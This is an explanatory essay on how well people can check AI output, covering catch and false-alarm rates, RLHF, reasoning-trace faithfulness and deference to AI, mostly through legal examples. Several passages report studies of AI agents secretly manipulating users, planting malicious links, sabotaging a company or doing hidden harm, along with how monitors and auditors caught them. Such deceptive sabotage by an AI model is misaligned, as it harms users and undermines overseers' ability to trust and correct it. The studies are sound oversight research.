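# Human Judgement as an External Guide to AI Systems, and the Limits of Human Oversight of Model Reasoning

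## What it means for people to guide an AI system from outside

In human oversight of AI, people check what an AI system produces and correct its mistakes. Some are paid to compare its answers during training. Others approve its work before anyone relies on it, or read the reasoning it writes out. Anyone who evaluates output in one of these ways is a judge, whatever their profession. The assumption is that judges can make corrections that the system could not have made itself.

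Suppose a lawyer in India represents the buyer of a flat. The seller has backed out, and a clause in the contract entitles the buyer to demand the flat itself instead of money. The lawyer asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether a court will enforce the clause. The model answers that such an order, called specific performance, is at the court's discretion and that the buyer should prepare to settle for damages. The answer is fluent and based on real cases, but it has been out of date since the Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018, which requires courts to grant specific performance, subject to exceptions.

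*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 contract disputes, asking each for a verdict, a statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The chatbots got 80 to 100% of the cases right on offer and acceptance and on capacity to contract. On the ten cases that depended on a 2018 amendment and related recent case law, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or more on nearly a third of all 60 cases. Ten cases is a small sample, and the chatbots were told to give a definite ruling as a Supreme Court justice, which may have raised their confidence scores.

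To correct the answer about the flat, the lawyer has to suspect it, although nothing in its wording marks it as doubtful. She has to know or find out that the law changed, and read the amended statute rather than an old commentary. She also has to work out whether the amendment governs this contract, which is hard if the contract is older than the amendment. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the change applied only to later contracts, then recalled that judgment in late 2024. Finally, she has to trust her own reading over a confidently worded answer, and if she fails at any of these steps, the client gets the wrong advice.

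### Two conditions for an external guide

A judge is an external guide to a model if two conditions hold: the judge is accurate where the model errs, and the judge's own errors are different from the model's. A judge who was right wherever the model was wrong would meet both conditions, because they would share none of the model's mistakes. Real judges meet the first condition only in part, so they may still share some of those mistakes.

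Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about specific performance and gets 20 wrong. A specialist who follows the legislation answers 16 of those 20 correctly and makes no mistakes on the other 80. The four she gets wrong all concern contracts older than the amendment. She learned the 2022 ruling as settled law from law reports that were also in the model's training text. She does well on the first condition but fails the second completely, because the model also makes every mistake she makes. Her agreement with the model on those four questions looks like confirmation, and a colleague who learned from the same reports would only add another vote for the wrong answer.

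A lawyer who has never handled a property contract would in effect be guessing at the questions. He would get about 10 of the 20 wrong and about 40 of the 80 wrong. His mistakes would be unrelated to the model's, so he would meet the second condition. He would still be useless as a check, because he would be as likely to object when the model is right as when it is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people and models make different errors, at least on routine work. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) describes a comparison in which one lawyer typed 9% instead of the 10% penalty in the instructions, while every AI tool reproduced the figure correctly. In another task, the parties' details were in a screenshot, and only the human lawyer copied them in full. Either side could have caught the other's mistake. *From Process to Evidence*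 (2026) sets out what lawyers need to know before they rely on legal AI, including failure rates for each task and a measure of how AI error differs from typical human error in the same field.

Careful reviewers can still miss errors in subjects they don't know well. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored educational videos, one of which placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the background to judge it. An AI model used as a judge flagged the error.

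### Where human judgement enters

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the parameters so that the words that actually came next receive higher probabilities. Human judgement already influences this stage, because people wrote the texts and developers chose which to include. John and colleagues suspect that chatbots still give the old rule on specific performance because judgments from before 2018 vastly outnumber later ones. They could observe only the chatbots' answers, so this remains a hypothesis.

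Pre-training yields a system that continues text in the manner of its sources, harmful and mistaken ones included. The usual next stage is reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

1. Raters, the judges whose verdicts developers use for training, rank several outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
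2. Where more than one rater has ranked the same output, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict from these rankings how well any output would do.
4. They adjust the language model's parameters so that its outputs score higher on the reward model.

In the last step, the reward model scores the answers instead of a person, so a mistake that raters make consistently can affect answers no rater saw. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' verdicts. Others have an AI judge rank answers using principles people have written, so human judgement enters through the principles and through the texts from which the judge learned to interpret them.

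Developers then test the model against reference answers, which people usually write or approve. These answers can be unreliable for open-ended work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, cites an experiment in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Agreement between a single professor's grade and the others' was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scoring a model against one professor's grades would therefore partly measure how closely the model resembles that professor.

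Once a model is in use, people can review its work. Engineers and regulators speak of a human in the loop when a person must approve an output, or can correct it, before it takes effect. The lawyer with the flat is in this position, and so were the lawyers whose failures *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) collects. All of them had the training to look up a citation, yet in one American case a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that a chatbot had invented. In another, a lawyer missed non-existent cases in a filing, and so did the trial court, which had the same training and relied on the cases in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

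Judges can also read a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their working before their final answer, in a passage called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace can affect the answer because the model generates text one piece at a time, and each new piece depends on everything before it. A trace for the flat might identify the statute, state that relief is discretionary and then weigh the buyer's conduct. A lawyer reading it could see the exact line where the model should have applied the 2018 amendment. How useful this is depends on the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer. Nothing in the training steps above guarantees that a trace is faithful.

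### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a judge checks. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects. Suppose a judge reviews 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong:

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
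| All outputs | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The catch rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. The false alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Evaluating a judge requires both rates, since a judge who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also a 100% false alarm rate.

These invented figures are close to measured ones. Dong and colleagues had 12 experts score the teaching videos unaided, then showed them an AI judge's scores and reasons and warned them that the AI could be wrong. The researchers had secretly replaced some scores with planted errors, each at least two points off the AI's original score on a five-point scale. The experts rejected 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a catch rate depends on both the judge and the kind of error, and does not carry over to subtler errors.

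False alarms take time to deal with, so a check that catches more errors can still do more harm overall. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a worked example with AI judges instead of people. Adding a detailed trace of the procedure behind each item cut missed errors from 7 to 0 per 1,000 items, half of them flawed, but raised false alarms from 195 to 300. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

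Measuring either rate also requires knowing which outputs are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if human labels stand in for the truth, the measured rates capture agreement with the labeller. If the labeller is wrong on a tenth of items, a flawless AI judge will appear to be wrong on a tenth of them, and a judge that copies all the labeller's mistakes will appear flawless. The paper gives a formula that recovers the true rates when the labeller's error rates are known. The formula holds only if the AI judge's verdicts are statistically independent of the labeller's, both among correct outputs and among incorrect ones, so it fails when the two share errors. This independence is the mathematical form of the second condition for an external guide.

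### Questions of fact and questions of what people want

So far "wrong" has meant wrong as a matter of fact. Coyne separates standards that hold whatever anyone believes from standards that people's beliefs and values create. Whether a dose of medicine is correct depends on the first kind of standard. A rater judging the dose is something like a witness, whose word counts only for as much as the rater knows, and even a unanimous panel can be mistaken. Whether a word is offensive depends on what a community finds offensive, so the right method is to ask a representative sample of that community, and disagreement within the sample is part of the answer. For questions that no standard settles, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, someone has to decide, and the issue is who has the right to.

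Developers have not always distinguished between these. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT "to our preferences", and they favored raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Screening raters for agreement makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the developer's taste, but on a question of fact it can remove the raters who know something the developer does not.

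A single contract can raise several kinds of question. The law determines whether the 2018 amendment covers the sale of the flat, but only the buyer can say whether they would rather have the flat or the money. The test of what a "reasonable person" would think or do, which courts apply to contracts, accidents and much else, falls between the two. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) summarises research in which Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel asked whether chatbots make such judgments as people do. Human judgement is a sensible yardstick there because the legal test refers partly to ordinary people's sense of what is reasonable.

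Some questions that call for interpretation have right answers, though, and are not matters of preference. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted a hidden contract term from its context, and their answers could be checked against the real term. Lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time and lawyers nearly 60%, where guessing would have given about 25%. The lawyers were wrong about two times in five on a question in their own field that had a definite answer.

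### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

When models were plainly worse than the people checking them, the first condition was met automatically for much of the models' work. That is no longer safe to assume. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), 16 American professors of contract law wrote answers to students' questions and then compared anonymous pairs of answers. In 2,918 comparisons between a human answer and a model's, the professors preferred the model's 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as likely to mislead students, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. According to the extract from the paper in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (2026), the models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which newer systems have since overtaken, and their lead was about as large on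 questions of recall, where answers can be checked against a source, as on questions of judgement.

The professors' preference does not prove the answers accurate, and the study would not reveal a mistake that professors and models share. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, co-author Sarath Sanga of Yale describes the measure as the professional standard lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments. Even so, a law school that picked one of the 16 professors at random to check the models' answers would probably have picked someone whose own answers the others rated lower than the models'. That person might still be a useful judge, since recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding one.

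Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025) reports on a study, now a year old, in which lawyers still beat the AI tools on four of ten types of question, by nine percentage points on average. Most of those types involved context or several jurisdictions.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda addresses how to train a model on the verdicts of raters who know less than it does, for example when they cannot tell by reading the model's code whether it will run. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a "dependency trap" in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there. They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people conversing with a model answered hard questions better than either did alone.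 They concluded that part of the gain probably came from people who knew things the model did not, as a lawyer might know of a 2018 amendment, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

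## When a human check reduces errors

Someone who could not have produced an answer can sometimes still check it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a lot of trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are right. Similarly, a lawyer may need a day to find a useful precedent but only a minute to confirm in a database that a cited precedent exists. Other errors are no easier to find than to avoid. If a model's memo leaves out a case that matters, the lawyer can discover the gap only by doing the research herself.

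People and models also tend to make different mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people and a language model read the same conversations between students and an AI tutor and judged whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. Some of the tutors had secret instructions to manipulate the student. Only the people spotted cases in which the tutor steered the conversation towards obtaining a researcher's email address, and only the model spotted suspicious links disguised as educational resources. Because of differences like these, a person and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity. A second AI may be a less useful partner than a person, because it can miss the same things as the system it monitors.

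People are also the authority on what they want. A model might accurately predict whether the buyer will choose the flat or the money, but the buyer decides whether that prediction was right. Xu and colleagues think this matters most in situations that are new to the AI, where it cannot reliably work out what people want.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result. If the advice about the flat is wrong, the client can sue the lawyer and her professional body can discipline her, but neither can do that to a chatbot. For reasons like this, the law in some fields requires a person to oversee the system. Accountability gives the lawyer a motive to check carefully, but it doesn't make errors easier to see, and the lawyers who filed invented precedents did so even though they were accountable for them.

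Authority and accountability are reasons to involve people even if their checks don't improve accuracy. Whether the checks reduce errors depends on three numbers.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, and a judge with catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f* reviews all of them. Assume that the judge repairs every wrong answer they reject and spoils every correct answer they reject. After the review, the remaining errors are the wrong answers the judge missed, *e*·(1 − *c*), plus the correct answers the judge spoiled, *f*·(1 − *e*). The review reduces errors only if this total is smaller than *e*:

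*e*·(1 − *c*) + *f*·(1 − *e*) < *e*

which simplifies to

*c*·*e* > *f*·(1 − *e*)

The left side is the share of all answers that the judge repairs, and the right side is the share that the judge spoils.

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a human judge catches 40% of its wrong answers and rejects 5% of its correct ones. Out of 100 answers, 10 are wrong, and the judge corrects 4 of them and misses 6. The judge also makes 4.5 of the 90 correct answers wrong, on average. The review therefore raises the number of errors from 10 to 10.5, even though the judge is eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one.

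Eight times is not enough because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Rearranging the condition gives *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, so the ratio the judge needs depends only on the AI's error rate:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate must exceed false alarm rate by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 1% | 99 |

At an error rate of 2%, a judge who rejects 5% of correct answers would do harm even if they caught every error. A judge who catches 40% of errors would have to reject fewer than about one in 120 correct answers to do more good than harm. As models improve, judges will probably also catch a smaller share of errors, because the obvious mistakes tend to disappear first.

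The same condition implies that a given judge reduces errors only for AIs with an error rate above *f*/(*c* + *f*). The experts who scored teaching videos had a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so on the same assumptions they would reduce errors only for an AI that was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

Those assumptions often overstate how many correct answers the judge spoils. A lawyer who wrongly doubts an answer may look up the statute, see that the model was right and leave the answer alone. If that happened four times out of five in the example, the judge would spoil 0.9 answers instead of 4.5, leaving 6.9 errors in the 100 answers. The assumptions can also overstate how many errors the judge corrects, since a judge can notice that an answer is wrong and replace it with a different wrong answer. The condition accounts for both possibilities if *c* is the share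 of wrong answers that the judge actually corrects and *f* is the share of correct answers that the judge spoils.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, but in medical imaging a missed tumour usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) accepts that it may therefore be worth keeping people involved if they prevent some of the rare and very harmful errors, even where an AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the condition becomes *k*·*c*·*e* > *f*·(1 − *e*). With an error rate of 2% and *k* = 10, the required ratio drops from 49 to 4.9, and the judge who catches 40% of errors and rejects 5% of correct answers becomes useful again.

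### Which combinations gained

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewer does. They converted the 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which measures differences in performance in standard deviations.

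The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, AI helped people, but using only the better performer would have been more accurate.

The results behind this average differed greatly depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but it was 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

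Two tasks show the difference well because they had the same experimental design and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. When identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. The AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so the required ratio was about 2.7 for both. People identifying birds well exceeded that ratio and must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. People judging hotel reviews changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

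Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. This fits the two tasks, but it is a hypothesis that the pooled data cannot test directly. If it is true, human oversight would be less reliable for systems that outperform their judges, because judges who fell behind a system would also lose the ability to tell which of its answers to reject.

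The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options, and checking an answer is a choice of this kind. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations gained 0.19, but this gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

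Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these results underestimate people. The typical experiment in the collection gave participants about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never told them whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn where the AI was weak. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both the AI's explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone by 0.30, although the range of plausible values included zero. When people got explanations without feedback, the combination fell short by 0.31.

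This comparison is between different studies, and no study in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. It is still plausible that feedback made the difference, since someone who never finds out when the AI was wrong can't learn which of its explanations to distrust. Many people who judge AI output in practice are in that position. A lawyer who approves a model's advice about a contract may not learn that it was wrong until a court rules on it years later, if ever.

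### Sending people only the doubtful answers

If a judge spoils too many correct answers, one remedy is to show the judge fewer of them. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and some signal picks out 40 answers that include 16 of the errors. To repair more answers than it spoils, a judge reviewing all 1,000 needs a catch rate more than 49 times its false alarm rate. For the selected 40, the catch rate only needs to be more than 1.5 times the false alarm rate. A judge with a 40% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate would repair 6.4 errors and spoil 1.2 correct answers among the 40. The same judge reviewing all 1,000 would repair 8 and spoil 49.

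The AI's own confidence is an obvious candidate for the signal. Confidence-based routing keeps the AI's answer when its confidence is high and otherwise lets a person decide. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, on 1,886 questions from nine existing test sets. The questions covered specialist knowledge, looking up facts, reasoning about long texts and detecting deception by AI systems. More than 420 people, recruited online, answered them without seeing GPT-5-mini's answers. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so AI may have influenced some of the "human" answers.

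For each question, the researchers compared the majority answer of about three people with the majority answer from 20 runs of GPT-5-mini. They dropped one test set on which the model was already right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952.

GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of those right and people got 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952 than GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers estimated that the study had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

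Part of the problem was that people could correct few of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The 19-point gap in accuracy between the two implies that the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28% of questions. Replacing every AI answer with the human one would have corrected about 29% of the wrong answers and made about 40% of the correct ones wrong.

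To find the 8.9%, the researchers used confidence scores. GPT-5-mini reported a score between 0 and 1 each time it answered a question. The researchers averaged the scores given with the majority answer, then calibrated them so that, for instance, answers scored at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The simplest routing rule used the AI's answer if its score reached a threshold and the human answer otherwise. A stricter rule used the human answer only if the AI's confidence was low and people's confidence was high. Every rule kept the AI's answer on roughly 93% to 99% of questions.

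On a mixed sample of 191 questions, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it was right. The best AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the questions that made the AI unsure were also hard for people. On the 122 test questions where its confidence was lowest, the AI got 37.7% right, and the majority answer among people was right on 35.2%. Low confidence did identify questions that the AI mostly got wrong, but people were no better at answering them.

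Detecting deception was different. One of the three test sets, SHADE-Arena, consists of records of AI agents doing office work, some of which were also secretly doing something harmful. People recognised kinds of fraud familiar from everyday life, while the model was better at detecting when an amount in a routine transaction didn't match the instructions. Because their errors were so different, there was a lot to gain from choosing correctly between the person and the model in each case. But on all three sets the AUROC was about 0.5, so GPT-5-mini's confidence gave no indication of when it was wrong. Calibration cannot fix this, because it changes what the scores mean without making them any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

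A signal other than confidence might work better. Xu and colleagues suggest sending technical threats to the AI and attempts at social manipulation to people, but they based this on patterns they noticed when reading the disagreements afterwards, and did not test it on new cases. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful division of labour at Anthropic. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company. An automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of them, and a person found the other two by reading the transcripts the auditor had scored as most worrying.

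### Helping people with the hardest questions

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's answers to the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. In one condition, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own. In another, the model divided each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered them. It passed the subtasks it was unsure of to a person, then combined all the answers into a final one.

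| Accuracy on the 122 low-confidence questions | Majority of people | Individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| Shown the AI's top two answers | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| Given subtasks | 29.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing the top two answers helped individuals a great deal, raising their accuracy just above the AI's 37.7%. But the AI's figure comes from a majority vote over 20 attempts, so it is fairer to compare it with a majority vote among people. Their majority vote was right on 47 questions with help and 43 without, compared with 46 for the AI.

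The improvement also came mostly on questions the AI had answered correctly, whereas an overseer is needed to catch its errors. On those questions, individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI had answered wrongly, it rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People improved mostly by accepting correct suggestions, but they also accepted many wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, 61% still went along with its suggestion. This is deference, which means adopting the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it right.

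Suggestions were most useful when they made checking easier. Someone who missed a detail in a long story can confirm it in a minute once they know what to look for. On tedious questions, such as evaluating a long chain of nested true-or-false statements, checking the suggestion took as much work as solving the problem, and some participants accepted a wrong answer to a question that people working alone had got right.

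Dividing the questions into parts improved accuracy when the parts were independent. Correct answers rose from 9 to 11 out of 20 on questions that required looking up several facts in turn, and from 6 to 10 out of 16 on questions about long stories. On graduate-level science questions, correct answers fell from 6 to 1 out of 12, because the problems required someone to weigh several specialist constraints at once.

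Delegation got all 17 questions about deception wrong. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a student to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this question into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that both forms of help improved people's accuracy on these questions, but their detailed results show that people were less accurate overall with delegation than without help. When they fed the assisted answers back into the routing system, accuracy on all 952 questions was 69.3% with the top two answers and 69.2% with subtasks, no better than routing without help.

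Better judges could still achieve complementarity. The participants had experience of evaluating AI but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, and a chemist would have done better on the chemistry. In an earlier fact-checking experiment that the paper cites, people were right 80.6% of the time, the AI 87.7%, and the two combined 89.3%. The combination gained 1.6 points over the AI alone when the gap between people and the AI was about seven points, compared with 0.4 points in the paper's own experiment, where the gap was 19. Two studies with different tasks don't establish a trend, but a larger gain with a narrower gap is consistent with the results for the bird photographs and the hotel reviews.

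The choice of model also matters. GPT-5-mini, which Xu and colleagues call a frontier model, is well behind the best systems as of late 2026. With a stronger model, the same participants would presumably have fewer errors to correct and would need a higher ratio. Only a new experiment could establish whether people would be good at finding the errors that remained.

### When the prediction comes first

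The 8.9% figure comes from people who had not seen GPT-5-mini's answers. In practice, a reviewer usually has the AI's output on the screen, which can lead them to a different conclusion than they would have reached alone.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patients who had an emergency from those who did not.

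Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than they did without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. On this measure, a drop of 100% means that the ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases, and a larger drop means that participants were more worried about the other cases than about the emergencies. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

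Working alone, the nurses had easily handled cases that the algorithm found difficult, so by the two conditions for an external guide they were well placed to correct it. Yet when a misleading prediction accompanied one of these routine cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, not that they were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

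To find out whether nurses would catch the algorithm's mistakes, a hospital would therefore have to measure *c* and *f* while the nurses can see the predictions, rather than test the nurses and the algorithm separately. It would also have to include enough badly wrong predictions to see what happens when the algorithm fails. A trial in which most predictions were good could show a substantial average improvement and still miss the cases where a nurse overlooked a patient they would have worried about without the prediction.

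## How people look for errors in an AI's answer, and where they miss them

The intensive care nurses knew enough to correct the algorithm and still followed its bad predictions, so knowledge is only part of what a judge needs. Catching an error usually takes five steps. For the lawyer advising on the flat, they would go like this:

1. She forms a view of her own, for instance that courts now have to order specific performance in most cases.
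2. She reads the model's answer closely enough to see what it claims.
3. She notices that "at the court's discretion" does not fit what she knows.
4. She checks the point in the amended statute.
5. She acts on what she finds and changes the advice.

The share of errors a judge catches is the product of her success rates at the five steps, each measured on the errors for which she succeeded at every earlier step. A judge who succeeds 80% of the time at each step catches 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the errors. If she never failed at one of the steps, she would still catch only about 41%.

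In practice, people don't always follow this order. A contradiction inside an answer can alert someone who had no view beforehand, and some people form a view only while checking. Separating the steps is still useful because a remedy for one may not help with another. Warning the lawyer that chatbots make mistakes might help her notice one, but it won't help her work out whether the amendment covers an older contract.

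Psychologists often explain deference to AI by automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to neglect evidence against it. But people also defer because an AI is usually right and they know little about the question, which can be reasonable. If an experiment only counts how often people follow wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether people followed it out of bias or because they had good reason to trust the AI.

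### Forming a view

People who don't know the answer to a question can still recognise that they don't know it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how an AI's advice affects this recognition. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and only some had access to an AI's advice.

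The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining:

| | Declined to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
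| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With these payments, answering makes sense only if someone is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with access to the AI were right far less often than that, but they answered nearly every question and lost about six cents on each. They probably did not see answering as a gamble. In a similar experiment that also asked people how confident they were, average confidence with money at stake was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. If those numbers are read as percentages, people with AI were too confident, but answering was reasonable given that confidence.

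The AI's advice affected participants even when they hadn't asked for it. When its answer appeared automatically and no money was at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. People were a little more careful when money was at stake. Those who could choose whether to consult the AI did so for an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when there was no money at stake.

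The experiments show that people adopt an AI's wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined or, in some cases, answered correctly. Because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, the results don't show that AI makes people worse at film questions in general. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone using one of them might well have done better than without AI. The experiments also can't measure how often people reject correct answers (the false alarm rate), because the AI gave hardly any.

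Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their choice of questions rules out sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and one whose own chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably have followed the advice.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this problem by varying whether the AI was right. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

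PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes three experiments in which participants could consult a chatbot whose hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory and 81 online. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

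If those effects stayed the same whatever the chatbot's error rate, access to it would improve overall accuracy as long as 25*p* > 15(1 − *p*), or *p* > 37.5%, where *p* is the share of questions the chatbot gets right. Even a rather poor chatbot would therefore help people who just want to get more answers right, but that improvement wouldn't mean they could be relied on to catch its errors.

The 15-point drop is unlikely to be due to the difficulty of checking, since anyone can reject a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in seconds by adding up the two prices. Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. It was more common among people who trusted AI more, who enjoyed effortful thinking less and who scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

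In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues had suggested that such feedback would help people learn when to distrust an AI. The feedback may have reduced deference here, but wrong answers from the chatbot still made people less accurate.

Both sets of experiments compared only final answers, so they can't show whether participants never formed a view or formed one and then gave it up. Making people think for themselves first would help those who never formed a view, but not necessarily those who gave theirs up.

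### Reading the answer

A reader can notice an answer's length and layout without taking in what it claims. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. The first questions were about real events and everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that don't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education.

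The evaluators tended to favour long, formally structured answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not work. Gemini answered the question about a delayed bus in 1,551 words and LeChat in 386, but Gemini's information was not correspondingly better. One evaluator criticised an answer for naming only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the question asked for one.

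The evaluators overlooked some fairly obvious errors. In one question, a traveller who could visit Japan only in mid-May wanted to see the cherry blossom. LeChat recommended three blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported misplaced information like this. When asked about the invented charter, Gemini correctly replied that it did not exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the field, and none of the evaluators objected.

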